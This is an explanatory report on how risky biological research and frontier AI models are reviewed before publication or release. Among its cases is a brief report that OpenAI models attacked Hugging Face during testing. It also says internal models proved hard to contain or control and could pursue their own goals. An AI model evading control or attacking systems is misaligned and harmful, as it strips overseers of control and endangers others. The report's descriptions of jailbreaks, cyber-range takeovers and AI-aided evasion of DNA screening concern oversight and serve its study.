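Journals seem to reject papers over safety or security very rarely. After the H5N1 dispute, the American Society for Microbiology created a committee to examine worrying papers submitted to its journals. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan said at a workshop that the society had asked authors for changes but had never rejected a paper on those grounds (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025).

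Journals sometimes publish research after a government asks them not to. In 2005 the US health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a study of how terrorists might poison the milk supply. The journal published it, arguing that open inquiry makes the public safer.

Refusals may be rare partly because dangerous papers are rare. NIH researchers who screened 3,444 progress reports from 2009 flagged 2.9 percent as possibly dual-use. Another team screened 734 research registrations, flagged 1.6 percent as possible dual-use research of concern, and decided on closer examination that none could readily cause public harm.

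Even a firm refusal might not stop a paper from being published, because the authors can try another journal, and most journals in Resnik's survey had no policy. Some preprint servers also screen for hazards, but Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press told the workshop that they need more resources and a clearer idea of what to worry about.

### Managed access

*Managed access* means giving hazardous data, methods or models only to vetted users. The H5N1 papers needed such a system in 2012, and a paper on AI and biosecurity used one in 2025.

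Companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. A team led by Microsoft researchers tested whether AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the screening software would miss them, and some versions got through. The team reported this to the software's developers, who improved their products before the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

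Other scientists need the data to check the result and build better screening, but the same data could help someone evade screening. The paper therefore describes the findings, while the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, controls access to the sensitive data and software. Applicants identify themselves and explain what they plan to do, and the level of access depends on how hazardous the material is. Keim had proposed a similar arrangement for the botulinum sequence.

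*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), extends the idea to AI models trained on biological data. It sorts models into four levels of risk and distinguishes between users who download a whole model and those who send requests to a model on somebody else's computers through an *application programming interface* (API).

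| Risk level | Example | Who may download the model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Covers proteins or genes from many kinds of organism, but without laboratory validation | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Designs versions of one gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | The same users, if they have a reason | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
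| 4: high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experiments to validate it | The same users, if a specific project requires it | The same users, if they have a reason |

The checks become stricter at each level. For level 2, a university email address might be enough. For level 3, the developer might hold a video call or look at identity documents and publications. For level 4, it would also verify the project, for instance by examining the grant or calling a colleague.

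API access needs lighter checks because the developer can watch for suspicious requests and cut off a user. Sharing a whole model or dataset is harder to control. As Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the 2025 workshop, "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control."

The people Carter and Butchello interviewed worried that these checks would favor scientists at rich, well-known institutions over equally legitimate ones elsewhere. Small academic teams may also struggle to keep vetting users for years after a project ends, so the report recommends that funders support shared vetting platforms.

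### From GPT-2 to secret methods

OpenAI tried a gradual release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs. It feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so in February it published only a small version. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

The delay gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to study misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text. Before the final release, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But two graduate students at Brown University had already published their own model of the same size in August, and they estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in computing. Withholding the full model had therefore kept a comparable model from the public for about six months.

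A staged release lets a developer stop if an early, small version causes trouble. Sever recommended the same approach to biologists in 2025. Staged release works best when the small version gives a fair idea of the large one. Releasing a model too weak to help a hacker, for example, would reveal little about the danger of a successor strong enough to do so.

The students could copy GPT-2 partly because OpenAI had described how it worked. By 2023 the company had stopped publishing such descriptions for its best models. The GPT-4 report omits the model's size, hardware, data and training method, and cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons. Leading companies that sell access to their models now commonly publish safety test results but keep their most valuable training methods secret.

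Keeping a method secret may not delay competitors for long. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not explain the training in detail. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model with its weights and a description of its method.

### Releasing model weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights has a working product and needs only suitable computers to run it, whereas someone who reads a paper about a dangerous virus still needs a laboratory and considerable skill to make the virus. Carter and Butchello point out that users can also remove an openly released model's safeguards. The team that retrained Evo 2 on human viruses could do so because the model's weights were public.

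Giving the weights only to approved people is risky too. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. One careless or dishonest recipient is enough to cause a leak, and the developer may never learn who it was.

The safest time to examine a model is before the first copy leaves the company, and the tests should include modifying the model as a hostile user might. For example, before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained the larger model further to make it as capable as it could in biology and hacking, and concluded that the model still fell short of the company's "High" risk level.

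That is a much better test than asking an unmodified model to misbehave, but it covers only the methods known at the time. Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins University warned the 2025 workshop that later advances can make information dangerous even if it was low-risk when released. The developer of an online service can then add safeguards or withdraw the model, but a developer that has published the weights can only warn people.

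### What *Bernstein* protects

The US government has limited power to stop publication. In *Bernstein*, a 1990s case over an encryption program, the State Department had demanded an export license for both the software and an academic paper. The district court found in 1996 that source code was protected speech, then ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint.

In 1999 a panel of appeals court judges agreed, two to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The full appeals court then withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules and the rehearing never took place. The 1999 ruling is therefore not binding. But in 2000 a different appeals court also found, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment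 protects source code.

A law requiring American researchers to get permission before publishing a training algorithm would face a serious challenge under these cases. A similar rule for model weights might survive, since Mark and Scher expect courts not to treat weights as speech. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a journal can still reject a paper and a company can forbid its employees to publish.

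Federal policy also favors openness. A presidential directive from the Reagan era, still in force when DiEuliis and Gronvall wrote in 2018, says that the products of basic research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If federally funded research is too dangerous to share, the government is supposed to classify it. That leaves officials little room to order the kind of limited sharing that the H5N1 papers needed.

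### Who could decide

The researchers know their work best, but they want credit for it and may know little about security. Imperiale said he had never heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, until he joined the NSABB. After the H5N1 dispute, Dutch advisers proposed a permanent commission that scientists could consult at any point in a project. The government rejected the idea in 2014 because it thought its own export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that neither office was independent.

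*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), written for projects at the American research organization RAND, asks the lead researcher to assess the risk of disclosure before submitting a proposal, by the midpoint of the project and at the end. Managers and an independent review body can then recommend publishing, withholding details or, in rare cases, stopping the work. Assessing the risk early avoids the problem Fouchier's critics faced, but the procedure still relies heavily on RAND to police itself.

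AI companies have a further conflict of interest because they can profit from secrecy. A training method that would help a reckless developer would also help a competitor, so a company can honestly give a safety reason for withholding something it would have kept secret anyway. Outsiders can't tell from the omission which reason mattered more, as when Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on how AI was speeding up its research.

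An independent reader who saw the full version could judge whether the danger was real. The company could also show good faith by sharing the material with vetted safety researchers who do not compete with it. Its willingness to share would be informative, as the botulinum case shows, because fear of terrorists was a reason to keep the sequence out of a journal but a poor reason to keep the bacteria from the CDC.

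The reader would need expertise, secure storage and funding that did not depend on pleasing the company. For the *Science* paper, Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep managing the data, which made a lasting arrangement possible, but the authors had asked for that arrangement themselves. A company that wants to keep its methods entirely secret is not obliged to show them to a group like IBBIS.

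## Deciding whether an AI system may be deployed

No American law requires a developer to ask permission before releasing a finished model to customers. California's SB 53 only holds large developers to safety frameworks they write themselves. The government can still intervene, as it did in June 2026 when officials made Anthropic withdraw two models that were already in use.

### Thresholds and the tests behind them

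By December 2025, twelve developers had published safety frameworks. METR found that nine of them set conditions for halting a deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Most frameworks rely on *capability thresholds*, which are capabilities that would require the company to have stronger safeguards if a model reached them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is developing a Critical one.

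OpenAI begins with automated tests, and staff choose in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold. They test a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker might find a way around the refusals. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can accept them or ask for more evidence, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies.

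If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reads a second report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each one and the risk that remains. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A test can show that a model has an ability, but a poor score does not show that the model lacks it, because users may find better prompts or tools after release. OpenAI therefore treats the results of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

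OpenAI took this cautious approach with Astra in August 2026. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, reports that further tests confirmed the concern and made Astra the company's first Critical model. OpenAI has since released it as GPT-6 Astra.

The framework did not yet specify which safeguards a Critical model needed. OpenAI had expected to update the text before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still updating it on August 18. The company therefore had to decide which safeguards were good enough when it already had the model and wanted to release it. Companies set thresholds early partly to avoid making that decision under commercial pressure.

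### Who can overrule whom

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a release. The company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse leadership's decision or order a different course.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then approve the report and decide on any plans to develop or deploy models. Afterward, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. This version took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current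 on December 2.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the evidence | Safety Advisory Group | Company experts, then other staff |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the board can do | Demand information and reverse the decision | Normally learns of the decision afterward; must approve some Risk Reports |
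| Outside review | Optional | Required for some heavily redacted reports, or if the Trust asks for it |

OpenAI's chief executive can release a model against the advice of the company's own specialists. Anthropic's chief executive seems to need the Responsible Scaling Officer to agree, but the policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. OpenAI's board has the more explicit power to intervene, but it would have to hear about a bad decision quickly to use it. Reviewers also depend on staff to bring models to them, and Microsoft once released a model without its safety board's approval.

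A Risk Report needs approval from Anthropic's board and the Trust only when the company relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that its models add little danger because other developers have similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the reports let Anthropic signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even if the company decides to proceed.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. The framework does not require the board's approval.

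Arguments from marginal risk are flawed because every company can use them at once. If three companies have equally dangerous models, each can point to the other two, and none has to stop. Board approval does not remove this flaw, but it involves people who do not run the business day to day.

Anthropic moved to this more flexible system in February, when it dropped its promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who did not want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Without a fixed rule, much depends on who can read the company's reasoning.

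At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full Risk Report, which makes it harder for executives to hide a weak argument from staff. An outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk. Anthropic announced in November that it had met that threshold, so its next heavily redacted report will probably need outside review.

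### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

The Safety Advisory Group depends on other staff to test models and explain the results. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. This was weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." But the two accounts agree on much of the new arrangement. Senior staff in existing teams now lead the work on separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness, now studies the implications of self-improving AI.

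The framework gives the Preparedness team no vote on releases, so the change did not alter who makes the decision, though it may have altered the evidence the decision-makers receive. Specialists who work alongside the engineers may notice problems sooner, and a central team's warnings can be filed and ignored. But TNW warns that no single team now has a complete view. If a model's hacking skills could help somebody steal biological data, for example, the cybersecurity and biology specialists might each consider the combined risk outside their job.

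OpenAI slowed Astra in early August, after the reported change, which shows that it could still hold back a model. But the company has not said who made that decision, so the slowdown is weak evidence for or against the new structure.

### Licensing without a license

An executive order of June 2, 2026, called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

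Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, the department acted after another company found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards, and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. The directive effectively cut off access to Fable worldwide. Anthropic restored both models on July 1, but Sexton writes that the administration did not explain why it had changed its mind or what had made the model safe.

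OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. That description is reasonable because if officials can withdraw a product within days of hearing about a flaw, a developer has good reason to get their approval before launch, whether or not the law requires it.

A normal licensing law would set out criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information. Judges in the *Bernstein* encryption case objected to an export licensing system on similar grounds.

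Sexton suspects that politics played a part. Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon, and officials did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the memo describes as similar to Fable 5. The evidence for that similarity is a comparison of the two models' coding ability, which reveals little about how easily someone could misuse them. Officials may also have known something about the jailbreak that they did not publish. Because they have not said, it is impossible to tell whether the decision was justified or political.

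On September 29, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's terms on internal controls, audits and board oversight as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

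### What a government test can show

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests leading models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. It also looks for ways around the models' safeguards, but it has no power to block a release.

On December 1, 2026, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A *cyber range* is a simulated network that testers can safely let a model attack. Zero Energy imitates a well-protected company's network, and its designers did not plant a way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

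OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April, so a decision-maker relying on results from the spring would have badly underestimated the models available by December. The institute concluded that the new result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, which is useful confirmation because the institute does not sell them.

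The test does not show what an ordinary customer could do with either model, because the institute had turned the safeguards off. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The test does not show whether a model would attack a network without being told to. Before approving a release, a decision-maker would also want skilled people to attack the version customers will use, with its safeguards on.

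A failure would have been harder to interpret. If a model can take over a network on a quarter of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent. Testers who stopped after ten runs would therefore sometimes conclude that a dangerous model was harmless. At $168 an attempt, an attacker would need four attempts on average to succeed and would spend $672.

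A published test is also less useful when it comes out after a model's release. Customers could already use both models when the institute's report came out. The institute may have told OpenAI about its findings earlier, but the public could not use them to judge the release decision in advance.

### The case for mandatory review

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models that developers submit voluntarily. Sexton objects that a company can stop cooperating at any time, and that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing. The memo proposes a budget of at least $100 million a year and a mandatory, independent evaluation of each new frontier model before its public release. Developers could not release a model that failed.

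The memo compares AI with nuclear energy, medicines and cars, which it says the government checks before they reach the public. Medicines are a fair comparison because a drug company must prove its case to a regulator before selling a drug, but cars are a poor one because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and regulators mostly check them afterward.

CAISI could make the decisions itself, or the government could license private auditors. The second idea appears in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But the bill does not require anyone to approve a model before release, so a model could reach the public before the secretary used this emergency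 power.

Some developers want legislation too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes a law built on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for frontier AI in general. OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory requirements. Their support suggests that leading companies could tolerate such rules, although a large company can afford the paperwork more easily than a small competitor.

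Delay is the most obvious drawback. Developers release new models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. In June 2026 it approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. A long review of an AI model would also delay people who want to use it to find and repair security flaws. Sexton would reduce this problem by giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first.

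Mandatory review could also make political interference easier. If CAISI controlled releases, a president could use that control to punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety. Using private auditors would limit the White House's influence over the evidence to some extent, but under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary would still make the decision. The companies would also pay their own auditors, which raises the same doubts as biosafety committees for hire.

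A third objection is that the tests are not good enough to show that a model is safe. OpenAI's tests, for example, have missed failures that appeared once staff began using a model. If a government certificate relied on similar tests, customers might trust a dangerous model more than they otherwise would. This is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but it is not a reason to ignore a failed test.

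The objections about delay and politics also apply to the current arrangement. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks under a process with no published rules. A law could set a deadline for each review and require officials to give written reasons. Sexton wants any decision to block a model to be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. These measures would make political interference easier to see and to challenge in court, though they would not stop a determined president from interfering.

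### Models that stay inside the company

A release review would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the models responsible were still in testing. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

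Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Anthropic's point is correct for some dangers. Withholding a model prevents strangers from using it to plan a cyberattack. But it does not stop the model from pursuing its own goals while staff use it. The company can also still use the model to speed up its research and build a more powerful one, while the public knows little about the current one.

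Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. Amodei still considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable. A pause on releases alone leaves the company free to train new models and let its staff use them.

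Anthropic's policy covers some of these models. If the company determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes sections on unreleased models and on the review before internal use. However, Anthropic itself decides when a model is dangerous enough to trigger the 30-day deadline, and staff may already be using the model by then.

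The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a model during development, but Congress has not passed it. A mandatory review of public releases only could make the problem worse, because a company could avoid the review by keeping its best model for its own staff.

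## How work has escaped review

A company breaks no rule if it avoids a release review by keeping a model for its own staff. There may also have been no violation in some of the best-known cases where risky work went ahead without the review that critics thought it needed. In other cases, someone with a clear duty to report did so late, or someone kept information from people entitled to see it. The horsepox and DEFUSE projects did not escape review, because reviewers approved the first and DARPA turned down the second.

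### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a preprint on why the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus caused milder disease. They had put omicron's spike protein on the original 2020 virus and infected a highly susceptible type of mouse. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the mice, while omicron killed none and the original virus killed all of them (Gillum and Vogel, 2022).

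The university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the work. According to CBS News, the scientists submitted the protocol that the commission approved in March 2020, more than a year and a half before anyone identified omicron. The commission may have approved changes later, but the original protocol cannot have described this experiment.

The P3CO framework, then in force, applied only if HHS funded the research and scientists could reasonably anticipate an enhanced pathogen. Offord reported in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* that NIAID, which had supported some of the team's other work, did not know this project involved a hybrid virus. Emily Erbelding, a NIAID official, said the institute would have wanted to discuss the plans in advance.

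The university replied that it had no duty to tell NIAID because it had paid for the experiments itself and the work involved no gain of function, according to The Brink's *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* (2022). It added that its scientists would have stopped and reported it if they had seen any sign that the virus was becoming more dangerous.

The evidence on funding mostly supports the university. NIH told GBH News (2022) that NIAID had not paid for the experiments. The preprint's acknowledgments listed five NIH grants, but Waters (2022), the university's head of research, told NIH that the authors should not have cited three of them. The other two had paid for shared laboratory instruments. But one of the three grants cited by mistake had helped pay for the system that the team used to build the hybrid. Federal money had therefore paid for important tools but not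 for the experiment. The director of the Boston team called this situation "a murky world", and the framework did not clearly cover it.

Whether the hybrid had gained a function depends on the virus it is compared with. It was less lethal to mice than the 2020 virus, the comparison the university made, but far more lethal than omicron. A scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?* worried about combining omicron's ability to evade antibodies with greater virulence. The team could have foreseen that combination, because the experiment was meant to test whether the spike explained omicron's mildness. If it did not, the hybrid would probably be about as deadly as the older virus.

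One member of the government's biosecurity advisory board told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) that the work appeared to meet the criteria for P3CO review. Other scientists thought it would probably have passed the review. The virologist Jesse Bloom noted that the virus was already everywhere and had evolved well beyond the variants in the experiment, so an escape would be unlikely to pose a serious threat. The lack of federal review may have made little difference to public safety in this case, but it left the university to decide whether the rule applied.

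After the press coverage, NIH wrote to the university to ask why the authors had cited the grants, and the university promised to correct the acknowledgments. According to The Brink's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories*, NIH's questions did not concern safety. Gillum and Vogel point out that, outside a few areas such as select agents, institutions face no legal liability for breaking policies of this kind.

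The July 2026 policy would cover a university-funded experiment like this one, but the university's annual report could arrive months after the work was done. The policy's list of seven dangerous outcomes also does not specify which strain to use for comparison.

### EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology

NIAID set a safety limit for EcoHealth's coronavirus research in Wuhan but did not check whether the scientists stayed within it.

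The limit dates from the funding pause that began in 2014. In May 2016, after reading a progress report, NIAID asked EcoHealth whether its planned hybrid viruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth thought the hybrids were highly unlikely to be dangerous and offered to stop and report if one grew much faster than expected or grew more efficiently in human airway cells. NIAID accepted that the pause did not apply and wrote a growth limit into the grant, but left out the test in human airway cells. The grant terms, reproduced in HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), required EcoHealth to stop all experiments with these viruses and send NIAID the data if any hybrid showed growth "greater than 1 log" above its parent strain.

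One log is a factor of ten:

increase in logs = log₁₀(growth of hybrid ÷ growth of parent)

If the parent strain produced 100,000 copies of itself and the hybrid produced 2 million, the increase would be 20-fold, or 1.3 log₁₀ units, and the team would have to stop.

NIAID accidentally left the condition out of the 2017 award notice. The version it restored in June 2018 still required EcoHealth to report excess growth immediately, but no longer required it to stop work automatically.

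EcoHealth's report on the grant's fifth year was due by the end of September 2019. EcoHealth submitted it on August 3, 2021, and NIH concluded that it described hybrids that had exceeded the limit. Under NIH's rules, staff should have asked for the missing report within 30 days of the deadline. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) found no evidence that they had asked before July 2021. The report came 11 days after the request, so a reminder in the fall of 2019 might have produced it almost two years earlier.

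EcoHealth disputed much of this.

| EcoHealth's position | Evidence on the point |
|---|---|
| It had already described the same experiment in its report of April 2018 | NIH experts thought the two reports probably described different experiments; the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks might have settled the question, but NIH never received them |
| The viruses did not show enhanced growth | NIH disagreed, and Democratic staff on a House subcommittee thought the data "arguably" showed it; the auditors did not assess the science |
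| NIH's computer system had locked its staff out | NIH's logs showed no lockout and recorded visits on 72 days; Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president, wrote in 2021 that staff had assumed they no longer needed to file the report |
| It did not have to hold the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks | Federal rules gave NIH a right to the records, but EcoHealth's contract with Wuhan lacked the required clause on access |

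Even if EcoHealth was right about the first point, it had mentioned the result only in a routine annual report. The auditors agreed with NIH that this was not immediate notification, but they also found that NIH had never clearly explained how, or how quickly, EcoHealth should notify it. There would have been much less room for dispute if the condition had specified a person to call and a deadline in hours.

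EcoHealth monitored its partner in part by meeting Wuhan scientists in person at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019, and by visiting the city at least once a year. EcoHealth did not get copies of the original data at these meetings, and the Wuhan institute stopped cooperating after the pandemic began. When NIH asked for the notebooks in November 2021 and again in January 2022, EcoHealth forwarded the requests to Wuhan and received nothing.

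NIH also made mistakes when it tried to act. In April 2020 it terminated EcoHealth's grant "for convenience", which was not a valid reason under federal rules, and did not tell EcoHealth how to appeal. NIH had to reinstate the grant that July, but immediately suspended it over safety concerns.

HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years in September 2023, after the institute failed to respond to the charges against it. HHS suspended EcoHealth in May 2024 and barred it for five years in January 2025. By then EcoHealth had dismissed Daszak, offered to accept an independent monitor and promised to do no more research on genetically recombined viruses. HHS decided that these changes came too late to be convincing. EcoHealth has since closed.

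The findings against EcoHealth concern late reports, missing records and a safety condition. They do not establish where COVID-19 came from, and they would hold whatever its origin. NIH told the auditors that it did not believe either of the disputed experiments was connected with the virus that caused the pandemic. The Congressional Research Service reports that a House subcommittee split over the virus's origin in December 2024. The majority thought a laboratory or research accident was the likely source, while the minority considered both that and a natural origin plausible.

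### Information kept from Congress and the public

Congress, reporters and campaigners can catch what a funder misses, but only if officials give them accurate information. Two cases involving NIAID show different ways this can fail.

#### The mpox experiment

In September 2022, Bernard Moss, a veteran poxvirus researcher at NIAID, told *Science* that he planned to put genes from the more lethal type of mpox virus, found in central Africa, into the milder type then spreading around the world. The proposal alarmed some scientists because it might make an already widespread virus more deadly, but mpox was not one of the 15 agents covered by the DURC policy.

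The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which oversees NIH, began asking about it that fall. In a June 2024 report, the committee's Republican staff wrote that HHS and NIH had told them for well over a year that nobody had formally proposed the experiment. The staff eventually saw documents showing that NIH's biosafety committee had approved it in 2015. They accused the agencies of misleading Congress and recommended taking the final review of such work away from NIAID.

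HHS replied that the experiment had never taken place. The committee's staff said the agencies had not produced documents to prove this. Moss's team had done the reverse experiment, putting genes from the milder virus into the deadlier one, which is less worrying because it would be expected to weaken the deadlier virus.

The 2015 approval is the best-established part of the accusation. It shows that the agencies gave Congress wrong information, but they may not have done so deliberately, because officials answering for a large agency may not have known about an old approval. There is also no proof that anyone did the dangerous version. The laboratory had the local approval it needed, so the failure was in Congress's oversight of NIH rather than in the laboratory's application to its biosafety committee.

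#### Emails outside the public record

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records. On August 18, 2026, David Morens, a former senior adviser at NIAID, pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States. NPR's *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records* (2026) reports that prosecutors had accused him of using personal email to hide exchanges about coronavirus research. A House subcommittee had obtained many of the messages in 2024. Morens's lawyer said he had taken responsibility, and Morens had apologized at earlier hearings.

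The guilty plea establishes the conspiracy, but not every claim in the indictment. The Washington Times (2026) quotes an email from the indictment in which Morens asked Daszak, "do I get a kickback???", after EcoHealth won a $7.5 million grant. Daszak answered that the kickback would be five more years of public-records requests. The exchange reads more like a joke than an offer of money. Court filings describe Daszak and another scientist as co-conspirators, but prosecutors had not charged either as of August, according to Legal Insurrection, a conservative blog.

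The case shows why an overseer should not depend entirely on an agency's own search of its files. A public-records officer who searches government accounts will not find a message that an official sent from a private account. The case is about records, and it does not show that any experiment was unsafe.

### The private laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022, Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly empty warehouse. The warehouse contained laboratory equipment, nearly 1,000 mice and many containers of biological material, some labeled with the names of pathogens such as HIV and the malaria parasite. The occupant, Prestige Biotech, was connected with the sale of pregnancy and COVID-19 tests and had no local business license.

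No one had a reason to visit under federal research rules, which generally do not cover privately funded work unless it involves listed agents, according to the Congressional Research Service.

CDC officials inspected the warehouse in 2023 and reported no evidence of select agents. In a report that November, a House committee on competition with China criticized the CDC for refusing to test the samples and relying on the labels. The CDC stood by its finding. Local officials had destroyed the material under a court order before the report came out, so nobody can now check what the unlabeled containers held.

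Federal prosecutors charged Jia Bei Zhu, who they said ran the business, with selling misbranded test kits and lying to the Food and Drug Administration. Zhu pleaded not guilty. The charges did not concern the pathogens, and a company that makes diagnostic tests can have ordinary reasons to keep infectious samples. The Reedley case is good evidence that a laboratory can handle pathogens without any research regulator knowing, but it is not evidence of a secret gain-of-function project.

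The 2026 policy would change little for such a company. The U.S. Government warns institutions without federal funding that failing to adopt similar procedures could affect their future eligibility for grants and contracts. This doesn't matter to a business that never intends to apply for them, though it does to a private research institute that might one day.

### AI tests and releases

AI companies have mostly escaped review that they promised to carry out themselves. Reporters and former employees revealed several of these cases.

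#### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases of OpenAI's models in Microsoft products. In June 2024, The New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that in late 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine containing the unreleased GPT-4 on users in India without waiting for the board's approval.

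Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article came out, the company acknowledged that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. It said the board had approved the work later.

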